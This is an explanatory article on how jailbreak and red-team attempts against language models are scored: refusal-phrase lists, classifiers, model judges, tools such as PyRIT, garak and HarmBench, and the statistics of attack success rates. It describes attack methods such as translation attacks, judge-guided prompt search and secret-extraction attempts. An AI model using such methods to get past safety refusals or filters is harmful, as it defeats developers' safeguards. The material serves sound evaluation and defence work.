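# Automated and human scoring of harmful outputs in AI red-teaming

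## Red-teaming campaigns, scorers and success rates

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully. It comes from security work, where a "red team" imitates an attacker so that the defenders find the weak points first. AI developers and researchers now red-team language models by sending them prompts that may draw out content they should refuse to produce, such as malware or disinformation, and examining the responses. The model or system under test is called the target. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the target to comply with a request that its developer wants it to refuse.

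For a long time, red-teaming mainly produced examples that showed developers what could go wrong. Increasingly, it produces a success rate, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and people use that rate to claim that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked. A person can judge whether a few hundred responses are harmful, but a large campaign produces far more, so a program usually judges them.

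### One attempt, from goal to rate

A campaign starts from a list of harmful goals, each written as a plain request. A person or program turns the request into an adversarial prompt, for instance by rewording it or adding text, though some attempts send the plain request unchanged as a baseline. The target then returns a response. Its response to an identical prompt can change with settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the output is) or the standing instructions.

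A scorer, also called a detector, evaluator, grader or judge, then gives the response a verdict, usually 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The scorer applies a success criterion, a definition of what counts as a harmful response, which may be unwritten. The average of the verdicts is the attack success rate (ASR), the campaign's main result.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which different scorers may judge the same response differently. The goal is to elicit a fake news story. The target responds with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false. A rule that searches for refusal phrases finds none, so it records a successful attack. A trained classifier may or may not flag the text, depending on whether its categories of harm include misinformation, and the verdict of a language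 model acting as judge may likewise depend on its instructions. A human reader may well decide that the headline could not plausibly hurt anyone.

### From hand-written attacks to automated campaigns

Two papers from 2022 show the older and newer ways of red-teaming, which overlapped in time. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had people do both the attacking and the judging. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk at $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and collected 38,961 attacks. After each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two candidate replies. At the end, the worker rated the whole attempt's success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, roughly 35% of attacks succeeded. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because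 they considered the concept complex and subjective, so each worker judged success by their own idea of harm.

The study also scored conversations automatically. The researchers used the workers' choices between replies as training data for a preference model, which gives each reply a harmlessness score, and took the lowest score in a conversation as the measure of how badly it had gone. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size, but by the preference model's scores, larger models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones. Some of that difference may come from circular measurement, since Anthropic had trained those same models to maximise a preference model's score.

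Ganguli and colleagues called fully manual red-teaming expensive and possibly slow at scale. Some months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), working mostly at DeepMind, had described a pipeline that needed no people for individual attempts in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model writes test questions, the target replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. Their first target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. For the classifier, they trained a much smaller model from the same family to recognise offensive replies, using an existing set of adversarial dialogues. They generated half a million questions, about thirteen times the number of attacks in the Anthropic dataset, and the classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

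Another variant also used the classifier's output as the reward for training the question-writing model. The rate of offensive replies then passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the question-writing model had converged on a single pattern that worked. The 40% figure therefore mostly describes one narrow kind of question. Perez and colleagues advised that a classifier that raises many false alarms should only surface candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They considered missed failures the worse problem, and they offered the method as a complement to manual testing.

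Automation spread because manual red-teaming can be inconsistent and needs skilled people and long preparation, which makes frequent or large tests impractical (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*). Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major research venues and found that 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR). Only 13 used human annotation, often alongside an automated scorer.

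### Three families of scorer

A rule-based scorer applies written rules, such as a list of refusal phrases or a text pattern to match. A classifier scorer is a model trained specifically to label responses as harmful or not. A model judge is a general language model prompted with instructions or a rubric for scoring responses. Of the 76 papers in the review, 14 used refusal matching, 39 used classifiers and 35 used model judges, and many used more than one. Frameworks such as HarmBench and garak package these scorers in different ways.

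The choice of scorer matters a good deal. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that different scorers define success differently, and that papers on attacks use them to compute success rates, papers on defences use them to measure robustness, and benchmarks use them to rank models.

### What goes into an attack success rate

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the rate as

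$$\mathrm{ASR}(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big(x_i, M(x_i)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th adversarial prompt, $M(x_i)$ is the target's response to it, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $E$ is the scorer, which returns 1 or 0 for each pair of prompt and response. If the scorer returns 1 for 30 responses out of 200, the ASR is 15%. The notation makes the rate explicitly a function of $E$. Swap the scorer while leaving every prompt and every response alone, and the ASR can change. Erez and colleagues complain that many people nevertheless read the figure as a property of the target. They illustrate the problem with a response that a keyword rule counts as a successful attack and a model judge correctly classes as a refusal.

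Success rates also depend on what is counted. The formula above counts attempts, whereas Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published rates reflect the share of harmful *goals* that the attacker reached, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. In one published comparison that they re-examined, one method got 392 sampled responses per goal and its rival got one. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each response, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. This increase comes entirely from counting a goal as reached when any response succeeds, and would occur even if every response were scored correctly.

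### Automated, fixed, deterministic and valid

"Automated", "fixed", "deterministic" and "valid" describe different properties of a scorer and are easy to confuse. A scorer is automated if a program assigns the verdict. It is fixed if its rules, weights, prompt and settings stay the same for the whole campaign, and deterministic if it always returns the same verdict for the same input. It is valid to the extent that its verdicts measure what they are supposed to.

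The list of refusal phrases in the fake-news case is automated, fixed as long as nobody edits it, and deterministic, because matching text against a list involves no chance. It still measures harm poorly when the target makes a joke instead of refusing. A model judge with a constant prompt and settings is also fixed, but if the settings include random sampling, it may give the same response a 1 on one call and a 0 on the next. A keyword list is deterministic, but it stops being fixed if someone changes it halfway through. Human scoring can also hold a criterion constant. For their own comparison, Wan and colleagues wrote a labelling guideline after a pilot round and froze it before one of them labelled 1,040 responses by hand.

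Behind this lies the distinction between reliability, which is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it, and validity, which is how far it captures the intended thing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the underlying problem with the example of a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus some error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

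If the ruler is unbiased, the errors average out and the mean of many readings approaches $h$. But on dating websites, both men and women overstate their heights, men more often and by more, so collecting more reports only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) treats random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity. It adds that research on model judges has concentrated on consistency and left validity relatively unexplored.

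A keyword rule that runs twice over the same stored responses will give the same ASR to the last decimal, with every systematic mistake repeated. More prompts do not cure this. They narrow the statistical uncertainty around a biased figure. (A fresh run is another matter, since the target may respond differently the second time, which is why Srivastava and colleagues call the ASR "session-specific".)

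Validity can also fail earlier, in the success criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A simple program could apply that definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Real criteria are more reasonable, but papers often don't state them. In the review by Wan and colleagues, 23 of the 76 papers gave no definition of harmfulness and only 5 developed their own.

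### Error rates and agreement, with an example

Suppose a campaign yields 1,000 responses, 100 of which are harmful. The scorer flags 90 of the harmful responses and 90 of the 900 harmless ones.

| | Scorer flags | Scorer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful responses that the scorer flags, here 90 out of 100, or 0.9. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 0.1. The scorer flags 180 of the 1,000 responses, so the reported ASR is 18% when the true figure is 10%, even though both rates look respectable. The scorer misjudges 10% of each group, but harmless responses are nine times as common, so it produces 90 false alarms and only 10 misses.

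Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, here 90 out of 180, or 50%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 90 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 90%. That accuracy is weak evidence of a good scorer, because one that never flagged anything would also reach 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds the level that chance alone would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, give the formula as

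$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share to expect if both parties assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall rates. Here $p_o$ is 0.9. The true labels mark 10% of responses as harmful and the scorer marks 18%, so chance agreement is $0.10 \times 0.18 + 0.90 \times 0.82 = 0.756$. Kappa is therefore $(0.9 - 0.756)/(1 - 0.756)$, or about 0.59, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The scorer that never flags anything gets exactly 0.

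Vanbelle and colleagues also recommend measuring agreement on positive and negative cases separately, because when positives are rare, negatives dominate the overall figure. Agreement on positives is the number of cases that both sides call harmful, divided by the average number that each side calls harmful. In the example, this is 90/140, or about 0.64, while agreement on harmless responses is about 0.94. Agreement on harmful responses usually matters more in red-teaming, since the purpose of a campaign is to find them.

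All of these measures need the inner cells of the table, but an ordinary campaign log contains only the bottom row, the 180 flags and 820 passes. To fill in the rest, someone has to decide which responses are truly harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating the scorer's sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled by hand. Mistakes in those labels pass into the estimates. If the scorer's error rates differ between targets, comparisons based on a single pooled estimate can be misleading.

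## How automated frameworks score responses

The scorer $E$ is a replaceable part of a larger program. A red-teaming framework sends prompts to the target, stores the responses and passes them to one or more scorers, which the user picks from a library or accepts as defaults. Microsoft's PyRIT, Nvidia's garak and the academic benchmark HarmBench all work this way. Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, recalls that PyRIT began with string matching, such as looking for a password or the word "Sorry" in the output. This worked for simple tests but not for more complex ones, so the team added model judges, and PyRIT's library now includes both.

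### Four ways to score the same response

Suppose a café tells its chatbot to keep the soup recipe secret, and an attacker tries to get it. The chatbot might reply "I'm sorry, but I can't share that" or "That one stays in the kitchen." Or it might say "I'm sorry, the chef will hate this" and then give the full recipe.

Refusal-phrase matching searches the response for a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't". It returns 0 if it finds any of them and 1 if it finds none, without checking whether the response contains a recipe. It scores the plain refusal correctly, but it counts "That one stays in the kitchen" as a successful attack because no listed phrase appears, and it counts the apologetic disclosure as a refusal.

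To train a classifier, people or a stronger model first label many responses as disclosures or not. Training then adjusts the classifier's weights so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. To score a new response, the program gets a probability of disclosure from the classifier, such as 0.83, and compares it with a cut-off, such as 0.5. With enough suitable examples, the classifier can learn that a response that apologizes and then gives a recipe is still a disclosure. It may do badly on text unlike its training data, such as a recipe written in verse.

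To use a model judge, the program fills in a template with the goal, the response and a rubric, such as "Answer True if a cook could make the soup from this response." It sends this to a language model, which returns a verdict in a format the program can read, often with a short explanation. Changing the criterion only requires editing the rubric, but every score requires a model call. Judges also make mistakes. Song describes PyRIT's judges flagging off-topic replies and harmless text that sounded dangerous, and missing harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite wording.

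The fourth option is to check a verifiable fact. The café's tester could plant an invented ingredient, "violet salt 42", in the secret recipe and search each response for that string. Inspect, the evaluation framework of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), has a built-in scorer for this search, which ignores capitalisation by default. A match is strong evidence that the secret got out, since the chatbot would not produce that string by chance. But if the chatbot gives away everything except the invented ingredient, the scorer returns 0.

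When the secret is a long text, the tester can compare hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code, so the tester can look for a match without keeping a readable copy. Changing one word changes the code completely, so scorers usually hash small overlapping chunks. For example, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the rug" each contain four three-word chunks. They share three of their five distinct chunks, which gives a similarity of 0.6. The scorer returns 1 if the similarity passes a chosen threshold.

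### PyRIT

PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Tool) is made of separate components. A converter rewrites a prompt, for example by translating it. An attack sends the prompt to the target and, in multi-turn versions, writes the next message based on the last reply. A scorer then rates the response. The names of these components have changed, so a description of a PyRIT campaign is hard to interpret without a version number. The original design had "orchestrators" where the documentation now has attacks, and according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0.0 renamed strategies to techniques and dropped the compatibility code for older versions. The package page for Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* lists 1.1.0 as the newest release.

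PyRIT's scorers return either true or false, or a number from 0 to 1. Microsoft's *True/False Scorers* divides the true/false scorers into fast and slow ones. The fast ones are deterministic and match text patterns on the user's own machine without calling a model. For example, one looks for anything shaped like an email address or telephone number. The slow ones use a model as a judge. The general-purpose judge decides whether the response met the attack's objective, unless the user supplies another question. Another judge returns true if the response fits a category of harm and records which category.

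PyRIT converts numerical scores from different scales to a common range. Microsoft's content filter, Azure Content Safety, rates severity from 0 to 7, while a typical judge rates it from 1 to 5. The conversion doesn't ensure that 0.5 from the filter and 0.5 from the judge describe equally severe content, although Microsoft's *Float-Scale Scorers* describes the converted scores as directly comparable. A user who needs a yes-or-no result sets a threshold, and PyRIT converts any score at or above it to true.

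Users can also combine several true/false scorers so that the result is true if all, any, or a majority of them return true. Talk Python To Me's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a podcast episode with the tool's developers, gives the example of counting a success only if the response is not a refusal and a judge finds violent content in it.

A scorer normally rates one response at a time, but a wrapper can give it the whole conversation, which matters for harms that build up over many messages, such as gradual persuasion. If a content filter blocks the response, or the response is an error, most PyRIT scorers return false or 0 and record the reason. This is sensible for blocked responses, since the attacker got nothing, but counting technical errors as failed attacks makes the target look safer than it is. If 200 attempts include 20 errors and 30 successes, the attack success rate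 is 15% with the errors included and 16.7% without them.

PyRIT sets no default judge model. Microsoft's *pyrit.score.SelfAskTrueFalseScorer*, the reference page for the general-purpose judge, lists the model as a required argument. Two PyRIT campaigns can therefore use the same scorer class and rubric but different judge models. To distinguish such configurations, PyRIT computes an identifying hash from the scorer's type, its prompts, the judge model's name, the temperature and other settings. Changing any of these changes the hash. If the company hosting the judge updated the model without changing its name, however, the hash would stay the same.

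The hash also links each configuration to its results on a human-labelled test set. Song says that members of Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred pairs of prompts and responses, because until then the team had only anecdotes about how well its judges worked. In Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, the five configurations with the highest F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) agree with the human labels on 74% to 83% of responses.

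The top configuration uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the response is a refusal, then inverts the answer. This catches 96% of the successful attacks, but only 76% of the responses it flags are real successes. The best configuration that directly judges whether the attack achieved its objective has higher precision (89%) but lower recall (70%). Dividing recall by precision gives the number of flags per true success. On Microsoft's test set, the inverted refusal check would therefore report a success rate about 26% higher than the human-scored rate, and the direct check would report one about 21% lower. PyRIT tags the configuration with the highest F1 as the best, which suits finding successful attacks more than estimating how common they are.

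A more consistent numerical scorer is not necessarily more accurate. On violent content, Azure's filter gave identical scores every time it rated the same response, but its scores differed from human scores by 0.24 on average. A GPT-4o judge was slightly less consistent but closer to the human scores, with an average difference of 0.16. This advantage may not hold for every type of harm, since a GPT-4o judge was off by 0.34 on average when it rated responses about software exploits.

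People choose the scorers for a PyRIT campaign, write the rubrics, and can change individual verdicts. Earlier versions of PyRIT had a human-in-the-loop scorer that showed each score to a person, who could accept or edit it. Microsoft's *Human in the Loop Scoring with Gradio* marks a later version of that tool as deprecated and directs users to a graphical interface called CoPyRIT. The podcast's summary recommends human scoring for new or ambiguous cases, to avoid "the false confidence of an 80% accurate auto-judge".

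### garak and Promptfoo

PyRIT users assemble their own campaigns, whereas garak is closer to a ready-made scan. garak pairs probes, which send adversarial prompts, with detectors, which check the outputs for signs of failure. Some detectors look for keywords and others use trained classifiers. A scan often produces tens of thousands of outputs, according to garak's *Understanding detectors*.

MitigationBypass, one of the keyword detectors, is a refusal-phrase matcher like the one in the café example. It reports a hit if none of its phrases appears in the response, ignoring capitalisation by default. The phrases come from ChatGPT refusals in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations used to train the Vicuna chatbot in 2023. A target that refuses in other words can therefore count as vulnerable, and newer models may well phrase their refusals differently from the ChatGPT of that time.

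garak also has detectors that use a model judge. One of them asks whether the target refused. Another asks whether the response contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal, using instructions that follow the benchmark JailbreakBench unless the user replaces them. These are different success criteria, and a response such as the joke headline about the pizza-powered Tesla can count as a hit under one and not under the other. A person's influence comes mainly before the scan, in choosing probes and detectors, and afterwards, in reading the outputs behind the hits.

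Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, also separates generating attacks from scoring responses. Its plugins generate adversarial inputs for a particular type of risk, and a grader marks each response as a pass or a fail, usually by giving a model judge a rubric for that risk. A pass means that the target withstood the attack, so it counts as 0 in the formula for the attack success rate. Users can change the judge model and adapt the rubric.

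Some frameworks also reuse scorers from others. IBM's red-teaming tool ARES has its own keyword rules and model judges, and according to IBM's *Evaluators Reference*, it can also run garak's detectors for encoding attacks. Two tools may therefore make the same scoring mistakes because they use the same scorer.

### HarmBench's pipeline and success criterion

PyRIT and garak leave much of the scoring to the user. HarmBench fixes nearly all of it because it is meant for comparing attacks and defences across papers. In the *HarmBench* paper, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. Among those that used model judges, some gave the judge the adversarial prompt, the response and a description of the behaviour the attacker wanted, while others left out the description. Without the description, a judge can assess whether a response is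 harmful but may have to infer the attacker's goal.

The benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours: 400 involve only text, and 110 also involve an image. In each run, the attack method first turns each behaviour into a set of test cases (the adversarial prompts). The target then generates a completion (its response) for each test case. It always chooses the most likely next token, so that the output isn't random, and stops at 512 tokens, because the length of a response can affect its score. Finally, a classifier receives the completion and the description of the behaviour, but not the adversarial prompt, and returns 1 or 0.

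A test case succeeds if the target exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to. If the behaviour is writing a certain kind of malicious program, code with bugs in it still counts. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate how well a model's safety measures work from how capable the model is, and a target that tries to help and fails has not refused. (StrongREJECT, another benchmark from 2024, instead scores how useful the response would be.)

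More detailed rules cover borderline cases. Very short or vague completions do not count, nor do those that discuss the behaviour without carrying it out. Harmful text about something other than the requested behaviour is also excluded. A completion with warnings counts if the behaviour still occurred. If the behaviour involves writing code, the completion must contain actual code. The team developed these rules over several months, often adding one when the existing rules did not address a test case.

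For copyright behaviours, in which the attacker wants the text of a book or song, HarmBench needs a stricter test than whether the model "clearly tried", because an attempt to recite a song is hard to tell apart from a new song in the same style. It compares hashed chunks of the completion with hashed chunks of the original, using MinHash, which tolerates small differences. The project can publish the hashes without distributing the protected text.

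Under the stricter rule, success rates for copyright behaviours are much lower than for other behaviours. They also rise in the largest models, whereas the researchers found no link between model size and robustness for the other behaviours. The researchers suggest that smaller models cannot reproduce the texts. If so, a low copyright score can mean either that a model is well protected or that it cannot reproduce the text. The "clearly tried" criterion avoids this ambiguity for other behaviours.

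### Training and checking HarmBench's classifier

For everything except copyright, the scorer is a version of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, with extra training for this one task. The team trained it to copy GPT-4's judgements instead of using GPT-4 itself because they wanted a scorer that would stay the same, and a company can change a closed model without notice or withdraw it.

The team first adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its labels agreed well with human ones. In each of 15 rounds, they generated roughly 10,000 to 15,000 varied completions from a pool of 10 to 20 chat models and had both GPT-4 and the current Llama 2 classifier label them. They added every case on which the two disagreed to the training set, then trained a fresh copy of Llama 2 on all the cases collected so far. The resulting classifier is static and anyone can run it, but it learned mostly from GPT-4's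 labels and only indirectly from people.

The classifier agreed with the human labels on 93.2% of 600 completions, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 using the instructions from PAIR, an earlier attack method. Mazeika and colleagues also tested scorers on three kinds of unusual completion. In the first, the model begins by refusing and then does what the attacker wanted, like the apologetic café chatbot. The second is a random harmless paragraph, and the third is harmful text about a different behaviour. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

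| Scorer | Agreement with human labels | Refusal, then the behaviour | Random harmless text | Harm of a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (refusal phrases) | 69.9 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| GPTFuzz (classifier) | 75.4 | 68.9 | 96.3 | 35.2 |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 66.9 | 50.8 | 99.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions | 88.4 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| HarmBench classifier | 93.2 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 93.4 |

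The refusal-phrase rule usually mistakes harmless paragraphs for successful attacks because they contain no refusal. The two older classifiers usually classify harmless text correctly but often miss the requested behaviour when it follows a refusal. GPTFuzz misclassifies most harmful text that is unrelated to the requested behaviour.

The 93.2% is probably a little high, because the team used the same 600 labels to tune GPT-4's instructions and to report the final agreement. They also picked the completions in pairs, one that their classifier had marked as a success and one as a failure. In a campaign where successes are rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the same agreement rate could hide many false alarms. The paper's description of the labelling mentions agreement between annotators but gives no figure, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 7% is classifier error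 and how much is human disagreement.

These results are also from 2024. Researchers have since continued to use the classifier, with the same weights, on responses from newer models. Agreement on text from Llama 2 and its contemporaries is only indirect evidence of how well the classifier scores responses from today's models.

### Steering an attack and judging it

Many automated attacks use a scorer during the campaign as well as at the end, and its output determines the next step. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, a verdict of "true" ends the attack immediately. Other methods generate many candidate prompts and use a scorer to choose which to develop further.

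A scorer that guides an attack also affects which responses the attack produces. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and an attack makes up to 20 attempts on a target that never produces a harmful one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The attack stops at the first false alarm, and if the same deterministic scorer also gives the final verdict, it flags that response again and the campaign records a success. Allowing more attempts raises the chance of a false success, because the search continues until it finds either a real failure of the target or a scorer error.

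One remedy is to use one scorer to decide when an attack should stop and another for the final verdict. Strands Agents, a toolkit from Amazon Web Services for building AI agents, does this in its experimental red-teaming module. Each attack strategy uses a lightweight check to decide when to stop. A model judge then reads the whole conversation and a record of any tools the target used, and scores the attack from 0 to 1 against a written success criterion. PyRIT users can do something similar by running a second scorer over stored responses, without querying the target again.

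HarmBench forbids optimising attacks against its main classifier, because Mazeika and colleagues noticed that PAIR and a related method, TAP, had used the same classifier to guide the search and to measure its success. They provide a second classifier for use during attacks, which they trained from a different base model, Mistral 7B, on half of the main classifier's training data. This second classifier agrees with the human labels 88.6% of the time.

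How much protection this gives depends on whether the two classifiers make different mistakes. The paper counts 51 errors for the in-campaign classifier and 41 for the main one, with 26 shared, and concludes that the classifiers are distinct enough. But when the in-campaign classifier is wrong, the main one is also wrong about half the time (26 out of 51), whereas independent errors would coincide only about 7% of the time. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, since 88.6% agreement on 600 examples implies about 68 errors for the in-campaign classifier rather than 51, but the main classifier would still share 38% of those 68 errors.

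In the earlier example, adding a second scorer with independent errors and the same 5% false positive rate would cut the chance of a false success from 64% to about 3%. If the second scorer repeated half of the first scorer's false alarms, the chance would still be 32%. Two classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so a human check of the flagged responses would be a more independent test.

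False negatives are harder to spot. If the steering scorer misses a harmful response, the attack continues and later responses may be harmless. DefectDojo's *PyRIT* describes the format for importing PyRIT results into a security tracker. Each result includes the number of turns and the scorer's verdict on the final response. Someone who reads only that verdict would not learn of an earlier harmful response, but could use the stored conversation identifier to go back and check.

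## Repeat runs: what a fixed scorer makes reproducible

Suppose a company adds a safety filter to its chatbot and runs the same red-teaming campaign before and after. The attack success rate falls from 30% to 20%, and the company wants to credit the filter. The argument for deterministic scoring is that it makes this inference possible:

1. Both campaigns need the same scorer, because different scorers can give different rates for the same responses.
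2. A deterministic scorer always gives the same text the same verdict.
3. Any change in the rate must therefore come from the prompts, the target or chance.
4. Other people can then re-run the campaign and audit the result.

People use "reproducible" to mean several things in red-teaming. Re-scoring means applying the scorer again to stored responses. Re-running means sending the prompts to the target again and scoring the new responses. Replication means that another team, working from the published description, reaches the same conclusion, for example that one model is safer than another. A deterministic scorer guarantees identical results only for re-scoring. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper about penetration testing with language models, advises developers to state which kind of reproducibility they offer, because customers soon lose trust when the numbers change.

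### The same scorer for both campaigns

Comparing attacks requires a common scorer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A refusal-phrase list gave it the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, and a model judge gave it the lowest, 2.7%. When the researchers read one response per request from one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses only translated the request back into English. Any difference between this attack's phrase-list rate and another attack's judge rate would mostly reflect the choice of scorer.

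Using the same scorer also means combining verdicts in the same way. The translation attack produced four responses per request, one for each language. With the phrase list, the attack counted as successful if any of the four contained no refusal phrase. The study's classifier classified only one response per request, which a separate scoring model had picked. A different rule for combining responses can change the success rate even if every individual verdict stays the same.

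While developing HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing only the number of tokens the target generates could change the success rate by up to 30% under refusal-phrase matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase. A target that always picks the most likely next token writes the same opening wherever the tester cuts it off, so a 512-token response contains every phrase in the 50-token version and perhaps others. The extra text can turn a "success" into a "refusal" but never the reverse. With the same prompts, target and phrase list, a study that cuts responses shorter will therefore report the same success rate or a higher one.

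HarmBench responded to this finding by using a fixed length of 512 tokens and a classifier that is less sensitive to length. Other researchers have not settled on a standard. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that some studies fix how much the target writes and others fix how much the judge reads. They prefer to score the complete response because it is closest to what a real user sees.

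### The same verdict for the same text

A fixed phrase list always gives the same response the same score, and it costs almost nothing to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes its list of 30 refusal phrases as "deterministic, free, and instantaneous". These properties made it practical to score about 215,000 responses.

A model with fixed weights can give nearly reproducible verdicts if its temperature is 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, by collecting ten verdicts per attack prompt. At temperature 0, requiring all ten verdicts to be "harmful" gave the same attack success rates as requiring one. At temperature 1, requiring all ten lowered the rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop was from 86% to 32%, for a multi-turn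 attack. Requiring all ten magnifies the noise, because a response that the classifier flags 90% of the time gets ten "harmful" verdicts in a row only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). The test set had only ten prompts, so these drops are rough estimates.

Judges that run on a company's servers are often inconsistent even at temperature 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

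In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four hosted judge models ten times over the same answers at temperature 0. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on close calls where the verdict changed at least once.

Ayyagari's judges rated the quality of answers, not harm. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) includes a small check on harm scoring, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled responses to harmful requests as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The target model Qwen 2.5 7B gave five byte-identical responses to 154 of the requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of these sets. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, it did so for 1 of 643 sets. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1, so some of this noise was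 probably avoidable.

A hosted judge can also become unavailable. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. HarmBench avoided this risk by training its own classifier.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove all variation

At temperature 0 a model always chooses the most likely next token, so identical requests should produce identical text. The text can still vary because computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, because each sum rounds back to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

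The order changes because servers process requests from many users together, in batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the hardware divides up its sums. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the model outputs, and the rest of the response depends on that token.

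Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this with 1,000 requests to a large Qwen model for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the low-level routines, called kernels, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

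The same fix works on test scores. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, re-ran 55 test items whose scores had changed with the batch conditions. Of these, 22 changed again with standard server software, and none changed with batch-invariant kernels.

Testers who run their own models can therefore make the outputs deterministic, though the models will run more slowly. Customers of a hosted service cannot install new kernels, and fixing the random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) does not guarantee identical outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports rare divergences among thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service. A judge that returns one word has fewer chances to diverge than a target that writes an essay, but its verdict can flip for the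 same reason if "harmful" and "harmless" are almost equally likely.

### What a changed rate can mean

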